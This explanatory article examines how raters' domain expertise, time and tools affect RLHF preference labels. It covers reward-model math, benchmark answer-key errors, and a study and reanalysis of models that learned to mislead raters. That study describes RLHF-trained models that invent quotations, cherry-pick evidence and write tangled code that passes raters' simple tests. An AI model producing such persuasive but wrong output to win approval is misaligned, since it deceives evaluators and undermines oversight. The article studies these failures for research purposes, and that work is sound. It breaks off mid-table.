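# How raters' domain expertise affects preference labels on hard tasks

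## What preference labels are and why hard tasks strain the people who give them

A preference label records a person's judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these labels in large numbers. They use the labels to train a model towards the answers people favour and to test whether one model does better than another. The people who give the labels are called raters, annotators or labelers.

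Preference labeling rests on the assumption that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert (2025) counts this among the method's core intuitions in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The assumption mostly seems true for a short poem or a holiday plan. It may fail on hard questions in medicine, law, mathematics or programming, because recognizing a wrong answer can take nearly as much knowledge as producing the right one.

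Suppose a woman who takes a prescription drug every day asks a chatbot whether she can add a second drug for a week. The model produces two answers. Answer A reads, "Yes. The drugs act on different organs, so they don't interfere with each other. Taking them with food will prevent an upset stomach." Answer B reads, "No. The second drug slows your body's breakdown of the first, which then builds up in your blood over several days. You should ask your pharmacist for an alternative." Both answers are fluent, polite and about the same length, but B is right, and following A could put her in hospital.

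### From a click to a trained model

The rater sees the prompt with the two answers side by side, reads instructions on what should count as better, and marks a choice. A common scale has five steps, from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight steps, which leaves no middle option for a tie. Lambert notes that developers have often reduced even the finer scales to a plain A-or-B signal before training. So a pharmacist who was certain about the drug question and a student who guessed can produce the same label.

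A preference label is also relative. The answer the rater chose is often better than the other without being correct in any absolute sense, and sometimes both are wrong.

The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters would favour. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward *r*. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

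P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability that a rater chooses one response over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of zero means even odds, and a larger gap makes the higher-scoring response more likely to be chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs.

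Suppose ten raters compare the drug answers and seven pick A, the dangerous one. If the reward model had only this pair to fit, the best fit would score A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, the gap at which σ equals 0.7. With nine votes out of ten for A, the gap would grow to about 2.2. The formula does not include what the drugs do in the body. A real reward model has to fit many thousands of pairs, so it picks up whatever the winning answers have in common, and if raters keep choosing the more confident answer, confidence raises the score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes the reward model as an approximation of human preferences and the true reward as unobserved.

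The last step gives the whole procedure its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, but this doesn't affect whether the model moves in the right direction. With the labels above, training pushes the model towards answers like A.

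*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, traces the problem to the difference between human approval and the actual quality of an answer. The reward model learns from approval and has no access to quality, so training can exploit any difference between the two. This includes differences caused by raters' mistakes, which would only add a little noise to an opinion poll.

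RLHF is now one of several stages of training. When a program can check the result, as with a mathematics problem whose answer is known, developers can build preference pairs automatically or reward correct answers directly. Other models also supply many of the labels, and nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and machine labels for the newest systems. According to Lambert, much of the remaining demand for human data is for new prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. The rater's competence therefore matters more than it did when the typical task was a conversational request.

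### Three ways an answer can be hard to judge

The rater may lack knowledge. Someone who has never studied how the body clears drugs cannot tell that "different organs" is a bad argument for safety, because it sounds like something a doctor would say. Another hour with the same text would not help her much. She still has to choose, so she relies on clarity, tone and how sure the answer sounds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even in a wrong answer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that behavioural scientists have long known that people give survey responses without holding any real opinion. They argue that developers should settle whether a response expresses a preference at all before asking how to combine it with others. Their main concern is judgments about values, but a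 forced choice between two pharmacological claims seems at least as likely to produce responses with no real opinion behind them.

The rater may lack time. A pharmacist could work out a drug interaction, but perhaps not in the ninety seconds that the pay per item justifies. Casper and colleagues point out that evaluators often earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, notes that tight deadlines push people towards superficial judgments and can inflate agreement for the wrong reasons. Hurried raters may agree, for example, only because they all used the same shortcut.

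Raters may also be unable to run or look up what a response claims. A rater with medical training and enough time may still lack a drug interaction database and information about the patient's kidneys, and a programmer may be able to read a piece of code but not execute it. Researchers call this partial observability. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses its effects on RLHF theoretically. If the developer assumes that raters see everything when they see only part, training can favour behaviour that merely looks good to them. Even if the developer knows exactly what the raters cannot see, their feedback may fit several different goals, with no way to tell from the data which is the right one.

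These difficulties often occur together but need different remedies: hiring someone who knows more, paying for more time, or providing tools and records. Casper and colleagues (2023) classed hasty mistakes and missing information as tractable within RLHF, but classed the difficulty of the task itself as fundamental, because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. Hiring specialists is an attempt to raise the level of difficulty that raters can handle. Their expertise is easily wasted, though, since a pharmacist with ninety seconds and no database may have little chance to use what she knows.

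### Who the raters are

Raters on hard tasks fall into a few groups that differ as much in how they came to the task as in what they know.

- A generalist rater is a crowdworker or contractor whom a developer or vendor hires without requiring professional knowledge of the subject. In the example this could be a careful graduate in history who labels forty pairs a day on every topic.
- A specialist rater is someone hired for verified training or practice in the subject of the answers, here a pharmacist or a physician.
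- A lay rater judges answers as a member of the public, for instance as a patient or a client. The woman who asked the question would be one.

A history graduate and a patient may know equally little about drug metabolism, but the graduate rates answers by following a developer's instructions, while the patient reports what works for her. Expertise depends on the subject, so a pharmacist is a lay rater when she rates answers about her own tenancy agreement.

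Expertise is also narrow. A surgeon and a hospital pharmacist both hold credentials that a vendor would file under "medicine", but only one of them checks drug combinations every day. Even the pharmacist may be unsure if the first drug is one that only a few specialised clinics prescribe. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, put this into the mathematics of RLHF. Their starting point is a standard model of a noisy judge, in which a number β measures how reliably the judge picks the option with the higher reward:

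P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β · (r(A) − r(B)))

A rater with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very large β nearly always picks the better option. Ordinary RLHF in effect gives everyone the same β. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β depend on both the rater and the pair being compared, so one person can be reliable on one question and close to guessing on the next. They also allow for questions outside every available rater's speciality, where nobody has a high β. They studied the idea with simulated teachers on simple control tasks, so their work describes the problem but doesn't measure it in people.

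Their model leaves out a case needed for the drug example. It keeps β above zero, so a rater without expertise chooses randomly at worst and never prefers the worse answer more often than the better one. But a persuasive wrong answer can convince most of the people who read it, which noise alone can't explain.

### Accuracy, agreement and shared error

Checking whether a label is right requires a reference answer, which is an answer or verdict established independently of the rater, for instance from a clinical interaction database. Label accuracy is the share of labels that match their reference answers. On hard tasks reference answers are scarce and expensive, so developers often measure agreement instead, which is how often raters give the same label, whether or not it is right.

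The two can differ widely. Here are invented figures for two pairs of raters, each judging 100 hard comparisons in which one answer is right and the other wrong.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pick the right answer | 25 | 60 |
| Both raters pick the wrong answer | 65 | 10 |
| The raters pick different answers | 10 | 30 |
| Agreement | 90% | 70% |
| Label accuracy | 30% | 75% |

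(Where two raters differ, one of them is right, so each such comparison adds one correct label out of two. For the first pair that gives 25 + 5 = 30%.)

The first pair of raters agrees on 90% of comparisons but is mostly wrong. Two raters who agree that often can have any average accuracy from 5% to 95%. High accuracy does imply high agreement, because two raters who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of such comparisons.

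Statisticians often correct agreement for chance. The best-known measure, Cohen's kappa, is (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If every rater in the table chooses the first-listed answer half the time, P_e is 0.5, and kappa is 0.8 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second. The correction accounts for chance matches but not for mistakes that raters share. James therefore treats agreement as evidence of reliability, the consistency with which people apply a scheme, and asks for separate evidence of validity, such as comparison with an external reference.

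*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes a common routine in which annotators first label a shared batch. Once they have shown that they agree, they may each label separate items alone to save time and money. The first pair in the table would easily pass such a check, while the second might go back for retraining.

One of the mistakes that matter most on hard tasks is the false positive, in which a rater accepts a wrong answer as right. A rater who votes for a wrong answer may not believe it, since she might doubt both answers and prefer the tone of one, but the reward model receives the same signal either way.

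A shared error is a mistake that most raters in a group make on the same item. Collecting more votes, the usual remedy for unreliable raters, does not correct it. If nine raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. If most people without training find the "different organs" argument convincing, asking a thousand of them will only confirm that they do.

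Specialists can share errors too. A generation of physicians may have learned the same rule about a drug before newer evidence overturned it, and James warns that homogeneous groups of experts may agree closely while amplifying their common biases. A specialist is still useful against the generalists' shared error because her mistakes should differ from theirs.

### Truth or another standard

The discussion so far assumes that raters are trying to give the right answer, which is true of only some labels. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that a rater may be extending the judgment of the system's designers to cases they have no time for, supplying evidence about facts or community opinion, or exercising authority as a representative of the public. One of his examples of a factual question is whether a model has a medication dosage right. Raters supply evidence on such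 questions, so developers should pick people with the relevant knowledge. High agreement is reasonable to look for on factual questions, but it is the wrong thing to look for when labels are meant to capture how a population's preferences vary.

But one click usually covers several of these at once. Suppose a third answer, C, gives B's correct warning in just two sentences, leaving out the mechanism and the symptoms to watch for. A pharmacist may prefer B because her profession expects full counselling, while the patient may prefer C because she will actually read it. The reference answer, that the combination is unsafe, is enough to choose between A and B but doesn't help with the choice between B and C.

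When a specialist and a generalist disagree about which of two answers is better, the specialist may have caught an error, or she may be applying the norms of her field to two equally correct answers. The label looks the same in both cases, but a developer who pays more for specialists' labels would want to know whether those labels are more accurate or reflect a different standard.

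## Graduate science questions: how often outsiders and specialists are right

Multiple-choice questions with a fixed answer key leave little room for taste, so if specialists match the key more often than other people do, they probably know more about the subject. The best-known set of such questions is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. Participants in GPQA don't compare chatbot answers, but their results give a rough idea of how well people with and without training in a science could do so.

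### What GPQA measured

Domain experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. People with PhDs in a question's field then tried to answer it, as did highly skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web freely and spent 30 minutes or more. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a public leaderboard of model scores, the specialists picked the right option 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing.

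The non-experts had web access and half an hour per question. These are far better conditions than a generalist rater usually gets, so 34% probably overestimates how often a generalist rater would answer these questions correctly.

The specialists' 65% rises to 74% if slips identified in hindsight are discounted. Slips made up about a quarter of their errors if the 74% counts them as right, or about a third if it drops those questions. The 74% is a fair measure of what the specialists knew, but the 65% seems more relevant to preference labels, because a slip reaches the reward model just like any other wrong label. Experts also wrote the answer key, so some of the specialists' "errors" may have been the question writers' mistakes.

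Companies that test models mostly use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. Vals AI, one of these companies, says the subset consists of questions that expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. This rule alone keeps the non-experts' score on Diamond at or below a third, so the score doesn't fairly measure their ability. LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks, puts expert accuracy on Diamond at 81.3%, which suggests that some questions were included despite expert errors. The two sets are easy to confuse. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, gives the 65% and 34% figures for Diamond, while LabIndex and Steel.dev give them for GPQA as a whole.

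### From picking an option to comparing two answers

A preference label involves two answers rather than four options. The simplest way to convert the scores is to suppose that a rater either knows the answer, with probability k, or guesses at random:

accuracy with four options = k + (1 − k)/4

accuracy with two options = k + (1 − k)/2

If the non-experts know the answers to 12 of 100 four-option questions and guess on the other 88, they get 22 of the guesses right, for a total of 34 correct answers. With only two options per question, they would guess 44 of the 88 correctly, for a total of 56.

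| | Four options | k | Two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts | 34% | 0.12 | 56% |
| Specialists | 65% | 0.53 | 77% |
| Specialists, discounting slips | 74% | 0.65 | 83% |

By this estimate, an outsider's label on a hard science question is only slightly better than a coin toss. A reward model fit to a single pair would score the right answer about 0.24 above the wrong one using outsiders' labels, and about 1.2 above it using specialists' labels. A majority vote would need between 35 and 40 outsiders to match one specialist's 77% accuracy, assuming the outsiders' errors were independent.

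These figures are calculated, and real comparisons could be easier. A chatbot usually gives reasons, and a rater who could never have derived the answer may still notice wrong units or a contradiction between steps. She can check the points where the two answers disagree. The formula also leaves out partial knowledge. A rater who can rule out two of the four options but can't choose between the other two will score 50%, which the formula converts to 67% on pairs. If the wrong answer in each pair were picked at random from the three wrong options, she would get 83%, because she would already have ruled it out two times out of three.

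But a model's wrong answer is often the tempting one, and it comes with an argument. Suppose the non-experts hold a misconception on 20 of the 100 questions and always choose the tempting wrong option there, know about 19 answers, and guess the rest. They still score 34% with four options, but when they choose between only the right answer and the tempting one, they are right on just 49% of pairs. If their four-option score stays at 34%, every three additional questions with a misconception mean one fewer correct pair, so they fall below chance once misconceptions affect more than 18 questions in 100. Beyond that point, adding votes makes the result worse. The 34% average is possible with or without such misconceptions.

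### Wrong answers in the key

Specialists also make mistakes when they write the questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors submitted each question with an answer and a rationale, and several leading models tried to answer it. The question went forward only if the models failed, though multiple-choice questions were allowed one lucky guess. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then judged them, but they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

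This procedure tends to concentrate errors. A question with a wrong key nearly always passes the model filter, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. If, for illustration, 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and no model's answer matched one, all 3,500 would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that passed, and a reviewer with five minutes would have to spot them.

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and a group of independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology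 answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions in response.

One disputed question was how long an opened single-dose ampule stays usable in a sterile environment. The contributor's answer was one hour. FutureHouse read the US pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring pharmacists to use ampules immediately. It suspected that a misleading presentation slide had caused the mistake. Another question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have only ever made five atoms of it, and predictions suggest that it would be a solid.

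Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. In their own peer review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, experts disputed about 18% of the questions, or 25% when one expert's objection was enough to count a question as disputed. They estimated 15.4% for the whole public set, after two audits of 300 questions each in which the original authors could rebut objections. They argued that one reviewer can easily miss a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, and that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't look up.

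The point about lone reviewers is fair, but it applies equally to lone question writers. An answer that rests on unpublished experiments may well be true, but hardly anyone else can check it, so it makes a poor reference answer. Question writers who defended their questions also had a stake in the outcome, since an accepted question brought co-authorship and sometimes a prize. None of these percentages is strictly an error rate, because experts can dispute a correct answer and published literature can be wrong. Even so, by the organisers' own estimate, roughly one question in six or seven remains open to dispute after review.

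In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which builds language models, published *HLE-Verified*, a larger check covering all 2,500 items. They confirmed 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions may have fixed only a faulty rationale or a formatting problem, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Among the 1,832 items that failed the initial check, the reviewers judged the answer wrong or otherwise invalid in 36.8% of mathematics items and 38.2% of biology and medicine items. About 66% of the rationales were invalid in both fields. A right final answer can rest on bad reasoning, which is one reason to grade proofs step by step. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers mostly couldn't decide either way.

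One of the wrong answer keys shows how a specialist can know her subject and still get a question wrong. The question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose the next words and a target model accept or reject them. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The contributor answered "less than 1", reasoning that different routines on a graphics chip produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues corrected this to exactly 1, because with identical models the acceptance rule compares two identical probabilities. The contributor may have been right about real hardware, but the question was about the algorithm.

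### How the errors came to light

Hard mathematics problems can take experts a long time to check, even though mathematics should be the field where they can settle an answer for good. The research organisation Epoch AI commissioned the original problems in FrontierMath from expert mathematicians, and other mathematicians vetted them. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so checking a solution from scratch takes about as long as solving the problem.

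In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and began a human review. It reported the results on 12 June in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. As with Zhai's revisions, a correction does not necessarily mean that the original answer was wrong, since a problem may only have lacked an assumption.

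The corrections raised models' scores significantly, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top. The order of the models stayed broadly similar, according to a summary of Epoch's posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. So the faulty keys had mostly made the models look weaker than they were, and had distorted the comparison between them less.

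All three audits used AI systems to find suspicious items, a method that works much better now than it would have a few years ago. Suppose 10% of keys are wrong and a model never matches a wrong key. If the model answers only 10% of questions correctly, about 11% of its mismatches with the key are due to a faulty key. If it answers 95% correctly, about 69% are. The best model in Phan and colleagues' original table scored 13.4%, so a mismatch then was very weak evidence of a faulty key.

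Screening with models won't catch an error that the model and the question writer share, though. FutureHouse noticed that AI research tools often arrived at the same one-hour answer for the ampule, apparently from the same slide. Screening this way can also inflate the corrected scores. Zhai and colleagues found that eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points on items where the question or the answer had been faulty. Part of that gain may come from the method, because they used repeated attempts by leading models to help find the suspect items.

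### When the model beats the specialist

By June 2026 the top models scored 93–94% on GPQA Diamond, according to LabIndex, well above the experts' 81.3%. LabIndex also cites Epoch's estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. If so, someone who knew every answer could expect to score about 92%, plus perhaps two points from matching faulty answer keys by chance. The best models already score in that range, although Epoch thought scores could still rise slightly. The models may also have memorized some answers, because the questions have been online since 2023.

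When a model is more accurate than a specialist, a disagreement between them is more often the specialist's mistake than the model's. Suppose a specialist who is right 81% of the time and a model that is right 94% of the time answer the same questions, and their errors are independent. Out of every 100 questions, the model will be right and the specialist wrong on about 18, and the reverse will happen on about 5. If she marks the model's answer as wrong whenever it differs from her own, she will be mistaken more than three times as often as she catches an error. She may do better after reading the model's reasoning, or she may simply defer to it.

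One specialist's quick verdict is too unreliable to serve as the reference answer on closed questions like these. The audits produced stronger evidence because they combined several sources, including experts with time to work through an item, published literature and repeated attempts by models. At both Alibaba and Epoch, people still had to decide whether the answer key or the model was wrong when the two disagreed.

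## Fluent but wrong answers: an experiment on misled raters and its reanalysis

Chatbots, unlike exam questions, can defend their wrong answers and so persuade raters who would otherwise have doubted them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), presented in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how often raters accept such answers and whether RLHF makes the errors harder to catch. A later reanalysis found serious faults in how they had trained their models, but it did not repeat the human ratings.

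### Timed verdicts on stories and programs

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues cut the four options to two, the right one and the most popular wrong one. A model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. The rater saw the passage, the options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The reference answers came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit.

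The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic puzzles. A model wrote a Python program, and the rater had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. Raters could run the program on their own inputs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the puzzle's unit tests, which feed it an input and check its output. Each puzzle had 34 tests on average. In both tasks, raters judged a single answer rather than giving a preference label, but a rater who believes a wrong answer would presumably favour it in a comparison too.

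For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Everyone first judged ten practice arguments. The researchers then removed those who did badly or always agreed with the model's argument, which left 35 people. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python, and kept 10.

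The practice round was a sensible precaution, because self-reported expertise can be unreliable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Those who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the other crowdworkers and 80.8% for a group of local students. The self-described experts probably did no better than other crowdworkers because the recruiting platform's "English language" expertise category didn't make clear that it meant linguistics.

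Raters also had a financial incentive to be accurate. In the reading task, a correct verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, so a fast and accurate rater could make $60 an hour or more. In programming, a rater who claimed full confidence earned $9 if she was right and $1 if she was wrong. Claiming 75% confidence earned her $4 or $2, and answering "unsure" earned $2. A rater with even odds of being right would therefore average $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

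For each task, the raters judged answers to 250 questions from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version wrote each answer. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's earlier ratings of arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the puzzle's two simplest tests. This was a fair imitation of the raters, who had written about 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

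| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column shows the false positive rate on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. It rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. Raters' overall approval of the answers rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points, while their accuracy barely improved.

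Most raters made more errors on the trained model's answers (71% and 76% of them in the two reading setups, and nine out of ten in programming), so a few poorly chosen raters don't explain the result. The raters didn't put in less effort on those answers either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

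In the first setup, raters evaluating the trained model did worse than chance, which suggests shared errors rather than noise. But with only 250 questions, a figure like 58.5% could easily be off by six points.

### How the wrong answers got past the raters

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Raters often noticed when the starting version did it, because the inventions were irrelevant or nonsensical. Its arguments also sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained version defended the same option throughout, and its inventions were more convincing. On a question about redirecting funds towards open-access journals, it supported the wrong option with a long quotation full of figures on what open access would add to the British and Australian economies. Wen and colleagues classify the quotation as fabricated, but the rater accepted the model's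 answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

Raters can catch an invented quotation by searching the passage for it, but the search won't show whether a real quotation was chosen selectively. One question was whether the Belphins, beings in a story, were robots or aliens. The trained model argued for aliens, the wrong answer, using fragments of the story that seemed to fit. The rater concluded that it had supplied the necessary evidence, but she would have needed the rest of the story to see the mistake.

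In programming, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read than the starting model's, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow a program tested it, typically with three to five inputs, and the wrong programs often passed. One program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was fully confident in it, although it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The starting model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a rater tried. They also contained errors that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

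This is roughly what we would expect from the reward, because training favoured programs that pass simple tests, and those were the kind the raters wrote. A rater who tried very large or unusual inputs might have caught many more errors.

### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published their reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in ICLR's blog track in 2026. They had planned to build on the experiment and began by reproducing the reading setup that used Chatbot Arena votes. Their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

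Chandna and colleagues traced this to the code. During training, the program cut each passage off after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of the questions as no longer answerable from the shortened version. The starting model, Llama 2, could take in only 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but not nearly this much.

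The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but not the story. They could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the text. The model in training usually could not determine the right answer, and correct answers earned no extra reward, so the main way left to increase its reward was to produce more convincing arguments.

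Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup and ran it again. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which meant switching to Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer inputs. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%. A start so far below chance probably means that unfinished answers counted as wrong.)

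In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the lost learning. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This run therefore does not support their claim that missing information alone caused that pattern, because the change of model or prompts must also have mattered. The model could still have become more persuasive while its accuracy stayed near chance, and only new human ratings would show whether it did.

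They collected no such ratings, and they reran only one of the three setups, partly because each run used eight high-end processors for about three days. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off 30–35% of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't test how much this mattered, but in the version they posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the programming result.

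The LessWrong version includes a reply from the original authors. They say they deliberately used flawed reward models to imitate flawed human supervision, and that they never explicitly rewarded deception or trained the model on examples of it. They argue that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem. They withheld the story from the reward model because real judges with little time can't check every answer against a long text.

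The last point is only partly convincing. The raters in this experiment had the passage, and a person can look up a name or a quotation in it in three minutes. The reward model had less information than the raters it replaced. The reply also fits badly with the original paper, which attributes the misleading answers to "standard, innocuous practices" and doesn't discuss the shortened passages. An appendix table omits the passage from the reward models' inputs, but it also omits it from the trained model's inputs, even though that model received at least the opening.

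A control experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the same diagnosis. When they rewarded the model for correct answers instead of approval, accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute that this experiment shows how strongly the incentive works in ordinary RLHF.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that, in a different setup, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). So approval and misleading language can rise together. But a satisfied evaluator hasn't necessarily judged an answer to be true, so these figures are little evidence of how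 often raters make mistakes.

### Skill without time

The faults in training don't affect the finding that raters made many errors, because a rater who accepts a wrong answer is mistaken however the model came to write it. Even before RLHF, raters accepted 41–47% of the wrong reading answers and about 30% of the wrong programs. Their judgments of the reading answers were right 57–59% of the time, close to the 56% estimated above for skilled non-experts choosing between two answers to a GPQA question.

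The cause was different, though. The GPQA non-experts had half an hour and web access but lacked training in the subject. The QuALITY raters needed no special training, but they had only three minutes, and the average passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The programming raters knew the language and could run the code, though they may have lacked a professional tester's skill at finding awkward inputs.

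Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare raters of different ability, so their experiment can't show whether specialists would have been misled by the same answers. Testing that would require novices and professionals to judge identical answers under identical time limits. The experiment does show that relevant skill, screening and a bonus for accuracy aren't enough to keep raters from being misled when checking an answer takes longer than the time they have.

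### Assertiveness, length and polish

The trained model's answers differed from the earlier ones in several ways, so we can't tell which features misled people. Two experiments from 2023 deliberately varied the style of answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to respond either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rate.

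| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers' tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The crowdworkers found errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious answers and 9% in assertive ones.

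The researchers knew what they were testing, so their judgments could be biased. The instruction also changed more than tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers found more.

Hosking and colleagues rightly put "expert" in quotation marks when labelling their own verdicts, because checking a product description doesn't require professional training. Time is a more likely explanation for the gap than expertise. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair and a median of just over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error.

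The raters' general impression of an answer also seems to have affected how they judged its specific qualities. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer written for a different prompt, they marked it as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. A separate group's overall quality scores depended much more on whether the model had refused to answer than on whether the answer contained a factual error. These scores also rose with length until answers became repetitive.

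In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts written by people with versions that a language model had reworked. They tended to find the reworked versions clearer and more exciting, but they disagreed about trustworthiness. Some clearly favoured the human originals, while others strongly preferred the reworked texts. The raters weren't judging whether the science was right.

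Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came closer to separating style from accuracy. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions that differed in length, factual errors and quality of English, and corrected the answers by hand. Two groups of judges compared the versions in pairs: 377 crowdworkers and 20 "experts" with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The results are Elo ratings, which rescale the Bradley-Terry model so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, with a tie counted as half a win.

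| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | "Experts" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct, about 100 words, bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

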